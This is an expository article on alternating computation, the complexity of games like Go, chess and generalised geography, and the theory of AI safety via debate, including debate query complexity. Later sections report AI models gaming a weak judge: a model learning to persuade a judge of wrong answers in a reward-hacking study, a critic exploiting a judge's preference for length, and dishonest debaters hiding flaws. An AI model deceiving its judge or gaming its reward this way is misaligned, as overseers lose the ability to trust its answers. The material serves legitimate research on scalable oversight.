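In the 1970s, alternation attracted interest as a model of parallel computing, as in Kozen's 1976 paper *On parallelism in Turing machines*. Chandra and colleagues describe a machine in which a process, the parent, starts a separate process for each possible next step. These new processes run at the same time, without communicating with one another, and report acceptance or rejection to the parent. The parent accepts if at least one of them accepts when it is in an existential state, and only if they all accept when it is in a universal state.

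Other models of parallel machines had led researchers to the parallel computation thesis, which holds that time on a parallel machine and memory on an ordinary one are the same up to a polynomial. Savitch and Stimson, in *Time bounded random access machines with parallel processing*, proved this for polynomial time on machines that make recursive calls in parallel. Fortune and Wyllie, in *Parallelism in Random Access Machines*, proved it for processors that share one memory. AP = PSPACE also fits the thesis, which is not a theorem because it doesn't define which parallel machines are reasonable. Chandra and colleagues concluded that, if the thesis is right, alternating machines are among the most powerful parallel machines, up to a polynomial.

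They also wrote that "the ultimate usefulness of alternation remains to be seen". Alternation has since become a standard tool for proving that problems are hard. For instance, *Weak Bisimulation Finiteness of Pushdown Systems With Deterministic ε-Transitions Is 2-ExpTime-Complete* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a program whose only unlimited memory is a stack behaves like a system with finitely many states. It proves that this problem can encode any alternating machine with exponential memory. The problem therefore takes doubly exponential time, by the same theorem that gives EXPTIME for polynomial memory.

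The parallel machine would be impractical to build because the number of processes can grow exponentially. If every process starts two more, there are 2¹⁰⁰ processes after 100 steps, about 10³⁰. A debate with 100 binary choices has the same tree, but Alice and Bob follow only one path through it.

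## Which board games are as hard as these debates?

In chess, Go and checkers, as in a debate, two players take turns and fixed rules decide who has won. Complexity theorists have proved that on large boards these games are at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Some are probably harder, and how hard a game is depends largely on how long it can last.

### Why the boards have to grow

An ordinary Go board has 19 rows and 19 columns, and Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on it. Nobody will ever write down the best move for each, but Lichtenstein and Sipser pointed out in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that such a table could exist in principle, and looking up a move in a fixed table takes a fixed amount of time. Complexity theory measures how the work grows with the length of the question, and a question about a 19-by-19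 board never gets longer. The theorems are therefore about boards with n rows and n columns, for every n. Go can be played on larger boards without new rules, while in chess each side keeps one king and gets more of the other pieces as the board grows.

The question is whether a given player can force a win from a given position, which may come from the middle of a game. In Hex, two players fill hexagonal cells on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then copy that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts its owner. The answer for an empty board is therefore the same for every board size, although Demaine and Hearn report in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that nobody has found an efficient way to play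 the winning strategy. Deciding who can win from an arbitrary position is hard, but a proof of this does not show whether the opening position is hard, as Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged for Go.

### Generalised geography

In a children's game called geography, players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, so "Uganda" can follow "Peru". Nobody may repeat a name, and the first player who can't think of a name loses.

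We can draw this game as a directed graph, with a node for each place and an arrow to every place that could come next. Generalised geography allows any directed graph. A token starts on a marked node, and the players take turns moving it along an arrow to a node it hasn't visited before. A player who can't move loses.

A graph with N nodes allows fewer than N moves, so the depth-first search that handles other short games puts generalised geography in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, meaning that every problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. Schaefer proved this for a version in which the players use up arrows instead of nodes, and Lichtenstein and Sipser for the version here. To prove it, we only have to turn the formula game into a graph:

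1. For each variable, draw a diamond with a top node, two side nodes for the values 1 and 0, and a bottom node. Arrows lead from the top to each side and from each side to the bottom.
2. Draw an arrow from the bottom of each diamond to the top of the next. The token starts at the top of the first.
3. After the last diamond, draw an arrow to a node for each clause.
4. From each clause, draw an arrow to a node for each of its literals.
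5. From each literal, draw an arrow back to the side node that makes it true. The literal x₂ leads to the side "x₂ = 1", and "not x₂" leads to "x₂ = 0".

Whoever chooses the side sets the variable. Each choice of side comes three moves after the previous one, so Alice and Bob take turns choosing. Lichtenstein and Sipser assume that Bob sets the last variable, so it is also his turn when the token reaches the clauses. If Alice sets the last variable, adding one node before the clauses makes it Bob's turn there.

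### A game on 22 nodes

Take the true formula from the three-move debate:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)]

Its graph has 22 nodes and 30 arrows. Twelve of the nodes are in the diamonds, three are clauses, six are literals, and one is extra. The table shows one game in which Alice opens correctly and another in which she makes the losing choice x₁ = 0.

| Move | Player | Alice opens with x₁ = 1 | Alice opens with x₁ = 0 |
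|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | side x₁ = 1 | side x₁ = 0 |
| 2 | Bob | bottom of diamond 1 | bottom of diamond 1 |
| 3 | Alice | top of diamond 2 | top of diamond 2 |
| 4 | Bob | side x₂ = 0 | side x₂ = 0 |
| 5 | Alice | bottom of diamond 2 | bottom of diamond 2 |
| 6 | Bob | top of diamond 3 | top of diamond 3 |
| 7 | Alice | side x₃ = 1 | side x₃ = 1 |
| 8 | Bob | bottom of diamond 3 | bottom of diamond 3 |
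| 9 | Alice | extra node | extra node |
| 10 | Bob | clause (x₂ or x₃) | clause (x₁ or x₂) |
| 11 | Alice | literal x₃ | literal x₁ |
| 12 | Bob | cannot move, so Alice wins | side x₁ = 1 |
| 13 | Alice | – | cannot move, so Bob wins |

In the first game, Bob objects at move 10 that the clause (x₂ or x₃) is false. Alice answers that x₃ is true. The only arrow from there leads to the side x₃ = 1, which the token visited at move 7, so Bob is stuck. Picking another clause wouldn't have helped him, because all three are true.

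In the second game, Bob's objection is sound, so every literal Alice can name is false. She names x₁, and Bob moves to the side x₁ = 1, which is still free. The only arrow from there leads to the bottom of the first diamond, where the token has already been.

The separate nodes for literals are necessary. If arrows led from a clause directly to the diamonds, Alice would have to move to a side node. She could reach only the unvisited ones, which belong to false literals. Bob would then be stuck because the node below has already been visited, so Alice would win by naming a false literal instead of a true one.

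For n variables and m clauses of three literals, the graph has at most 4n + 4m + 1 nodes, so a program can build it in polynomial time. Generalised geography is therefore PSPACE-complete. This means Alice and Bob could hold any debate covered by Theorem 1 by moving a token around a graph, while the judge only checks that they follow the arrows and never revisit a node.

### From geography to Go

Lichtenstein and Sipser used geography to prove that Go is PSPACE-hard. In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

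Corridors on a flat board can't cross, so the first step is to replace each crossing of arrows in the graph with a small piece of graph, without changing which player wins. The next step is to build the graph out of stones. White has a huge group that Black has almost surrounded, so large that its survival decides the game. White can save it only by breaking out through a gap and connecting to a group with two eyes. The gap leads into a network of corridors with the same shape as the graph.

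Black plays Alice's role and White plays Bob's. At each junction, one of them chooses which way to go. A player who departs from the expected moves soon loses. The stones also record where play has been. When the players return to a diamond to test a literal, Black wins if they passed through that side before; otherwise White wins.

The proof does not show that Go is PSPACE-complete, because capturing stones frees points for new ones, and Lichtenstein and Sipser knew of no polynomial limit on the length of a game. They noted that completeness would follow easily from such a limit.

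### Short games and long games

The table lists the main results for n-by-n boards, as reported by Demaine and Hearn and in Bläser and Czerner's *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026). A ko is a position in Go where the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, so longer cycles remain possible.

| Game | Longest possible game | Difficulty | Proved by |
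|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | n² moves | PSPACE-complete | Reisch, 1981 |
| Othello | n² − 4 placements | PSPACE-complete | Iwata and Kasai, 1994 |
| Go positions without kos | no polynomial limit known | PSPACE-hard | Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980 |
| Checkers with a draw rule | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Fraenkel and colleagues, 1978 |
| Chess with a draw rule | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | Storer |
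| Chess without a draw rule | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981 |
| Go under Japanese rules | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete | Robson, 1983 |
| Checkers without a draw rule | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete | Robson, 1984 |

Games of Hex and Othello are short because every move fills a place on the board. To limit the length of checkers games, Fraenkel and colleagues declare a draw once both players have made n³ moves without a capture or an advance by an ordinary piece. Each ordinary piece can advance fewer than n times, and there are at most about n²/2 pieces, so a game lasts at most a constant multiple of n⁶ moves.

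Without such a rule, pieces can move back and forth, and the board acts as a memory that the players keep overwriting. The game then works like an alternating machine with polynomial memory, which is why these games can be EXPTIME-hard. The first games proved EXPTIME-complete were abstract ones that Stockmeyer and Chandra published in 1979. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), only PSPACE-hardness results existed for Go and checkers until then. One of the 1979 games, Peek, is close to the formula game, except that players can reverse their earlier choices. A box holds a stack of plates with holes in them, and each plate slides between two positions. On each turn a player moves one of their own plates or passes, and the first to line up a hole through every plate wins. With 100 movable plates there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and the players may go through a great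 many of them.

No polynomial-time method can solve unlimited chess, because the game is EXPTIME-complete and P is provably smaller than EXPTIME. Hex is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out.

The complexity of a chess problem depends on how many moves are allowed. In a mate-in-k problem, one must decide whether a player can force checkmate within k moves. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020) list the known results in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*. The problem is in P if k is fixed, PSPACE-complete if k can grow polynomially with the board, and EXPTIME-complete if k can grow exponentially or has no limit.

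The result for fixed k differs from the result for debates, where one move already covers NP, because a chess player has far fewer options per move. A chess player chooses among perhaps 30 moves, and a mate in two takes three turns, so a program can check all of the roughly 27,000 sequences. A single 100-bit move in a debate has 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

Long games are this hard only if the players oppose each other. In a helpmate problem, Black and White cooperate to get Black checkmated. The solution may take exponentially many moves, but Brunner and colleagues proved that the problem is only PSPACE-complete. A nondeterministic machine can guess the moves one at a time while storing only the current board, so by Savitch's theorem an ordinary machine can also solve the problem with polynomial memory.

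Forbidding repeated positions, as the Chinese rules of Go do, guarantees that every game ends, but it can make the winner harder to find because whether a move is legal depends on the entire history of the game. Robson proved in 1984 that chess and checkers become EXPSPACE-complete under this rule, the same class as debates whose judge can store an exponentially long transcript. Robson's method didn't work for Go. In November 2026, Bläser and Czerner proved the same result for Go when the input includes a logic circuit identifying the positions that have already occurred. The case where the input contains only a board is still open.

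### A novice judging two experts

Irving and colleagues use Go to explain why debate might help a weak judge. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, recommends a move. Only a player of about the same strength can tell whether the move is good. But if two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end of the game, a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, and they take its success as a reason to be confident that debate can reach superhuman performance.

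Under perfect play, the comparison is exact. If Black can force a win from some position, a perfect Black will win, and the novice's count gives the right answer. With strong but imperfect players, the result is evidence about both the position and who plays better. The novice can't tell from the result which moves were mistakes, and Irving and colleagues remark that this is hard to know even after seeing the whole game.

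The novice can score the game by counting, but only if the experts play until the disputed stones are either captured or plainly safe. Experts often stop earlier, once both can see which stones are dead, meaning their owner can't save them from capture. A novice may not see which stones those are. Bläser and Czerner cite a proof by Crâşmaru that deciding whether Black can capture a given group is PSPACE-complete, so scoring an unfinished game may be as hard as the question the game was meant to settle.

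The game also has to end within a polynomial number of moves, which is why the debate paper's PSPACE example is "turn limited Go". Without a limit, Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, so debates of polynomial length could decide it only if PSPACE equalled EXPTIME.

A turn limit changes the question slightly, because the rules must name a winner when time runs out, and a player who would lose the unlimited game may be able to stall until then. This would seldom matter in practice, because professional games hardly ever last more than 400 moves. But Tromp and Farnebäck describe games of more than 2 × 10⁴⁸ moves on an ordinary board, with no position repeated. They choose 155 points that each touch both a black area and a white area, and have the players run through every pattern on those points, one change at a time. While the pattern grows, Black adds stones to it. When it has to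 shrink, White captures them all and marks the points outside the pattern instead. The players have to cooperate, and pass whenever the next stone isn't theirs, so we can't infer from these games how long two opponents would need.

### Claiming that there isn't enough time

Some questions will be too hard for any debate of practical length. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by saying so, because otherwise the judge might get a wrong answer that looks like any other. The debater has to defend the claim, since debate would be useless if making it always won.

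Suppose a debate allows 100 moves and concerns a game that Alice is losing but can prolong past that limit. She claims that 100 moves are too few to settle the game. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to survive. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that 100 were enough. Otherwise, Alice's claim stands.

This works because "Bob can force a win within 100 moves" is a claim about a short game. As in the formula game, one of the two players must have a winning strategy, and the judge can see who won. This is the mate-in-k problem, with k set by the length of the debate. A debate can therefore settle whether there is enough time to answer a question, even when it can't answer the question itself.

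Two small game trees in the debate paper show that the existence of long lines of play is not enough for Alice. Each ending has a number, which Alice wants to be high and Bob wants to be low. They disagree about whether the value under optimal play is more than 4. They may make only two moves, although some lines need three.

In one tree, Bob can always reach an ending worth 4 or 2 within two moves, so the longer lines don't affect the value and Alice can't show that the question is unsettled. In the other tree, the true value is 5, but it depends on a line of three moves. Alice heads for that line, and Bob has to follow because his only alternative is an ending worth 10, which would prove him wrong at once. After two moves the line is still unfinished, so Alice has shown that two moves are not enough. She was also right that the value is more than 4, but she couldn't prove it in two moves.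 Go resembles the first tree, because its extremely long games hardly ever matter to players who are trying to win.

The vacation debate has no move counter to settle such a claim. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob respond with an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, even by being hard for the judge to compare with it. Whether he succeeds depends on how readily the judge calls two things incomparable. If the judge does so too readily, Alice will claim ignorance on almost every question, and the people running the debates will notice. They may not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice gives an answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

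## Why is it enough for the judge to see one line of argument?

Suppose Alice names a whole number, and Bob wins if he names a larger one. Bob can always win by adding 1 to her number. AIhub's *Practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) calls this winning strategy a "material proof" that for every number there is a larger one. If Alice says 7 and Bob says 8, that single game proves only that 8 is larger than 7. The judge of a debate also sees a single game, but if both debaters play optimally, the winner is the one who could have won against any replies.

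### The tree, the strategy and the line of play

In a debate of 20 yes-or-no moves, where the debaters alternate and Alice starts, the game tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A winning strategy for Alice specifies each of her ten moves based on Bob's moves so far. Bob's ten moves can go 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the strategy can lead to 1,024 different leaves, all of which are wins for Alice, and the debate ends at only one leaf.

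The answer is yes because Alice has a winning strategy. Checking the strategy's 1,024 leaves would be enough to prove this. The other 1,047,552 leaves can be ignored because Alice never lets the game reach them. In longer debates, such as the one about the 100-variable formula, a strategy has far too many leaves to check.

One debate reveals very little of a strategy. Alice's strategy contains one choice for her first move, two for her second (one for each reply by Bob), four for her third, and so on. These add up to 1,023 choices, of which the transcript shows ten. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) has a smaller example, in which one agent chooses left or right and then a second agent also chooses left or right. If both go left, the judge can't tell whether the second agent was copying the first or would have gone left anyway.

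Irving and colleagues describe the whole tree of possible debates as the reason for the answer, and a single path chosen by strong debaters as evidence about the tree. The quality of that evidence depends entirely on how well the debaters chose the path.

### Why optimal play ends at the right leaf

As in the formula game, exactly one debater can force a win from any position. Say that the position belongs to that debater, and suppose that the opening position belongs to Alice. If she follows a winning strategy, every later position belongs to her too:

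- On Alice's turn, at least one of the next positions belongs to her, since otherwise she couldn't force a win. Her strategy picks one that does.
- On Bob's turn, all of the next positions belong to her. If one belonged to Bob, he could move there and win.

The position after the first move therefore belongs to Alice. The same reasoning applies to every later move, so the leaf they reach also belongs to Alice. A leaf belongs to whoever wins there, so the judge finds for Alice. If the opening position belongs to Bob, the proof is the same with the names exchanged.

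The judge reaches the right verdict as long as the debater arguing for the true answer makes no mistakes. That debater starts in a winning position and can lose it only by making a mistake, so no move by the other debater, however clever, can change the verdict on its own.

### The branches nobody plays

The rest of the tree affects the verdict through the debaters' choices. If Bob could have won by moving differently on his third turn, an optimal Bob would have done so. When he loses, the judge can conclude that Alice had an answer to every alternative he did not choose. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write on a slide in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the debaters "understand the full tree" and the human verifies one path.

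In the vacation debate from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Alice loses the exchange about the passport. She could instead have objected that Bali is too hot. Bob would have replied that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob that it is January. The judge never hears these arguments, but if Alice is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, her loss over the passport is evidence that the objection about the heat would also have failed.

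This holds even if the passport isn't Alice's best objection. When every line loses, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one to another. The judge only needs to know that Alice would have chosen a winning line if there had been one. If her opponent might make a mistake, she does have a reason to pick the line most likely to win. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that zero-sum scoring gives a dishonest debater this incentive even when the chance of winning is slim.

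The judge can infer nothing from an unplayed branch if the debaters don't know what is in it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that human debaters could often build false arguments whose flaw neither side could find. This problem arises because finding optimal moves can take too much computation.

### Two debates with the same transcript

The formula from the three-move debate was true:

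∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)]

Suppose Alice blunders by opening with x₁ = 0. Bob replies x₂ = 0, and Alice ends with x₃ = 0. The judge finds that the clause (x₁ or x₂) fails and declares Bob the winner, which wrongly implies that the formula is false. Alice could have won by opening with x₁ = 1, but the transcript doesn't show this.

Replacing the last clause with (x₂ or not x₃) makes the formula false. The debaters could make the same three moves, and Bob would win because the same clause fails. This time the verdict is right and nobody has made a mistake, since Alice would have lost whatever she did. Nothing in the moves or the failed clause distinguishes the two cases. The judge could work out the truth alone with three variables, but no known method would be fast enough in general with 100.

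A correct verdict doesn't prove that the debaters played well, either. If Bob had played x₂ = 1 after Alice's blunder in the original game, she could have recovered by playing x₃ = 0. The judge would then have ruled correctly that the formula is true, even though both debaters had made a mistake.

### A judge who doesn't trust the debaters

If the judge assumes nothing about the debaters' skill, a win for Alice at one leaf shows only that at least one combination of moves satisfies the test H. This is an NP-type claim, with the transcript as its witness. It doesn't establish that Alice would still have won if Bob had moved differently.

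*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post from July 2020, raises this as a general caution that such theorems show the answer will be correct if the system is optimal, not that a polynomial-time person could verify it. The post puts the limit for debate at NP without the assumption of optimal play. It attributes this point to Irving and colleagues, but their own remark about NP concerns the one-move game.

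A commenter on the post took the objection further, arguing that if PSPACE is larger than P, nobody can build machines that play optimally on all these questions as they grow longer. The arguments for the safety of debate concern optimal play, so they don't show that any system people train will be safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if it provably converges under ideal conditions. That is a good reason to study the theorem, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the guarantee still doesn't extend to real systems.

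The NP limit applies to a judge who only reads a transcript. In an interactive proof, the judge asks one powerful but untrusted prover random questions, and a prover defending a false claim will almost certainly give an answer that the judge can catch. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. The judge relies on random questions instead of assuming that an opponent would have found any flaw.

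### Verdicts as rewards

The main reply to the objection is that the verdict is there to train the debaters. When Alice loses after opening with x₁ = 0, the verdict is wrong about the formula but right about her move. The loss also counts against her correct claim that the formula is true. But if she keeps practising and tries x₁ = 1, she will find that she can defend the claim against both of Bob's replies. A false claim has no such opening, so it will always lose once Bob has learned the best replies. Training therefore selects against answers that can't be defended against the best replies, without needing any single transcript to prove an answer correct.

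*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns this idea into a definition. A debate protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium of the game, the first debater correctly answers almost all questions drawn from a given distribution.

The same reasoning can justify telling judges to assume something that may be false. In 2019 experiments at OpenAI, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics problems and told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. If both are lying, the verdict may be worthless. But if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, two liars can't be in equilibrium, because at least one would do better by becoming honest. Bad verdicts between liars therefore don't change what optimal play is. Barnes and colleagues say they haven't resolved how this assumption might affect the training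 of AI systems.

Training could also fail to settle at the optimum. Irving and colleagues imagine a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, then one starts lying again and wins for a while. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play training should converge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the best recent evidence that the incentive works in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a language model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers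 only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6%, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, since people would use debate on questions where they couldn't tell when accuracy had begun to fall.

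This is evidence that debate selects against answers that lose to a good reply, but only in short debates far from optimal play. The main comparison had just two moves, a solution and a critique. It also depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without the limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost all problems, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long answers.

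### One refuted point decides the debate

Irving and colleagues propose a rule for AI debate in which refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however many others there are. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit if it leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered.

Long arguments need this rule because they branch. Suppose Alice supports her claim with three points, each of those with three more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points. If Bob had to answer all of them, the debate would be as large as the whole argument. But if one false point is enough to defeat the claim, he can choose one point at each level and reach the bottom in ten choices. This is fair when the claim depends on every point, as a count of primes in a range depends on the counts for both halves.

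Alice also must not be allowed to replace a point once Bob has refuted it. Otherwise she could bring up one alternative after another, and the debate would again have to cover the whole tree. "There exists" lets her choose any argument, but only once, so she should choose one that works.

Irving and colleagues measured the effect of such a commitment in a small experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other lied. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win if the judge chose any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

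Human judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one. Irving and colleagues therefore expect that judges may need explicit instructions. Barnes and colleagues found that in free discussion, dishonest debaters could often steer attention away from the weak parts of their case. They changed the format so that each new round dealt with one disputed claim, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

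The rule is harder to justify when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, none of them essential. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers do. Refuting one of them leaves 65, which is still a majority. The protocol still lets one paper decide the debate, because Alice must commit to an answer for each paper and loses if Bob picks one she got wrong. If there is really no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Even if Bob chose among the 66 at random, he would have about a one-in-four chance of picking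 a false one, and he could repeat the debate to improve his odds.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false answer could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. So Alice can lose while telling the truth if a bare majority is her only evidence.

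## How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

The judge follows only one line of play, not the whole tree, but even one line can be long. The debate about the machine with 100 memory cells takes 36,630 bits, and the judge in Theorem 1 reads all of them. In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how many of these bits the judge could skip. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge can skip nearly all of them.

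They call their measure debate query complexity. Fix a length n, and let f be the function that gives the right answer to every n-bit question. The judge looks up single bits of the question or the transcript, and each lookup can depend on the results of earlier ones. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number ℓ for which some judge reaches the right verdict under optimal play and never looks up more than ℓ bits. Bits of the question and bits of the transcript both count toward ℓ. The debaters can see everything, and the definition doesn't limit how much they write.

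### Cross-examination

For questions of a fixed length, any polynomial-time judge can be drawn as a logic circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a rule such as "and" or "or". The judge doesn't have to evaluate this circuit, because the debaters can do it. They first hold the debate as usual, and then continue as follows:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the judge's circuit. The output gate must have the value 1 for her to win.
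2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs. If an input is a bit of the question or of an earlier move, the judge reads the original bit.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the two inputs, or if he named the output gate and she gave it the value 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination. For example, the formula in the three-move debate was (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃). If the moves were x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the formula would be false and Alice should lose.

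| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ or x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | not x₂ or not x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 1 and gate 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (output) | gate 3 and gate 4 | 0 | 1 |

Bob names gate 4. The judge reads Alice's value of 1 for that gate and the values 0 and 1 for its inputs, and rules for Bob. If Bob had named gate 5, he would have lost, because Alice's value there is false but does follow from the values she gave for gates 3 and 4. Alice could have lied about gate 1 instead, and the judge would then have compared her value with x₁ and x₂. At least one of her values must fail to follow from its inputs, because otherwise every value would be true and the output would be 0.

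It takes three bits to name one of five gates, so the judge reads six bits here, twice as many as the three moves contain. The method pays off only for larger circuits. Naming one of m gates takes log₂ m bits, rounded up, so the judge reads

log₂ m + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. In the debate about the 100-cell machine, the judge makes about 49,000 single-bit comparisons, combines the results and checks one step. A circuit of 2¹⁸ gates, about 262,000, is more than enough for this, so the judge needs to read only 21 bits.

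The gate-by-gate debate, which follows a disputed value from the output back to an input, can require far more reading than cross-examination, because the judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one at the end. If a question has n = 1,000,000 bits and its circuit has n² gates and depth n, that debate requires about a million lookups, while cross-examination requires 43.

Cross-examining the new judge as well would not reduce the number further, because the new judge must be able to look up any of the m gates, and a circuit that can do so generally has at least about m gates.

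### Why the judge needs about log n bits

A judge who looks up at most ℓ bits has one possible place for the first lookup, at most two for the second, at most four for the third, and so on, which makes fewer than 2^ℓ possible places in total. Suppose the answer depends on every bit of the question, as it does when the question is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Then each of the question's n bits must be among those places, because flipping a missing bit would change the right answer for some question without changing the verdict. So 2^ℓ must be greater than n, and ℓ greater than log₂ n. For a question of a million bits, the judge has to read at least 20 bits.

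Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of lookups needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 lookups. Their proof uses two questions that differ in a single bit, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. If Alice follows her winning strategy for the first question while Bob follows his for the second, the resulting transcript could occur in a debate about either question. The judge has to say yes to the first and no to the second, and can tell them apart only by reading the differing bit.

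They also write that a million-bit question requires only around 20 lookups, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and the number that cross-examination achieves depends on the size of the judge's circuit. With n³ gates it would be 63, still very small compared with a million.

### PSPACE/poly

The paper's main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity at most a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the program also receives a hint of polynomial length, which depends only on the length of the input.

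The hint can be impossible to compute. Suppose the answer to every question of length n is yes if the n-th program on some list of all programs eventually stops, and no if it runs forever. No program can solve this problem for every n, but a one-bit hint for each length settles it, and a judge with that bit built in doesn't have to look up anything. Such problems are in the class because debate query complexity treats each length separately, so the judge for 100-bit questions can be unrelated to the judge for 101-bit questions. Theorem 1 has no hints because a single procedure has to handle all lengths.

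We can prove that every function in PSPACE/poly needs few lookups by taking the polynomial-time judge from Theorem 1 and building any hint into its circuit. The circuit has at most n^c gates for some constant c, so cross-examination takes at most c log₂ n + 3 lookups.

For the converse, suppose a judge makes at most a × log₂ n lookups. It has fewer than n^a possible places to look, and we can delete any round of the debate that contains none of them. Later moves might depend on a deleted round, so the debater with the winning strategy imagines some reply by the opponent in that round and continues as if it had happened, which is safe because the strategy wins against every reply. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each possible series of results. With this table as the hint, an ordinary program can search all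 possible debates in polynomial memory, as in the converse of Theorem 1.

### A link to the size of circuits

A function with a circuit of m gates needs at most log₂ m + 3 lookups. So proving that a function needs log₂ n + 6 lookups would show that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this would have been a breakthrough. Almost all functions need exponentially many gates, but researchers had found it very hard to prove that any particular function in P or NP needs more than a few gates per input bit. The best lower bound they cite is about 5n gates for n input bits. For circuits that can use any two-input gate, the record was 3.1n until a 2026 preprint raised it to 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).

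All these records fell in November. On the 24th, OpenAI published a lower bound for a type of network that detects repeated items in a list, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) states the consequence that some problem in P needs at least a constant times n(log n)^η gates, for some η greater than zero, though nobody has yet given a numerical value for η. This eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n, including 8n. A new record would now require proving a debate query complexity of log₂ n plus a term that grows faster than η log log n.

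But a lower bound on lookups can't separate P from PSPACE. Every function in PSPACE needs at most a constant times log n lookups, so such a bound can never prove that the function's circuits need more than a fixed power of n gates.

### Random bits instead of a pointer

More than 30 years earlier, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that the judge can read even less of the debate. The judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The judge always says yes if the true answer is yes and Alice plays well, and says yes with only a small probability if the true answer is no and Bob plays well.

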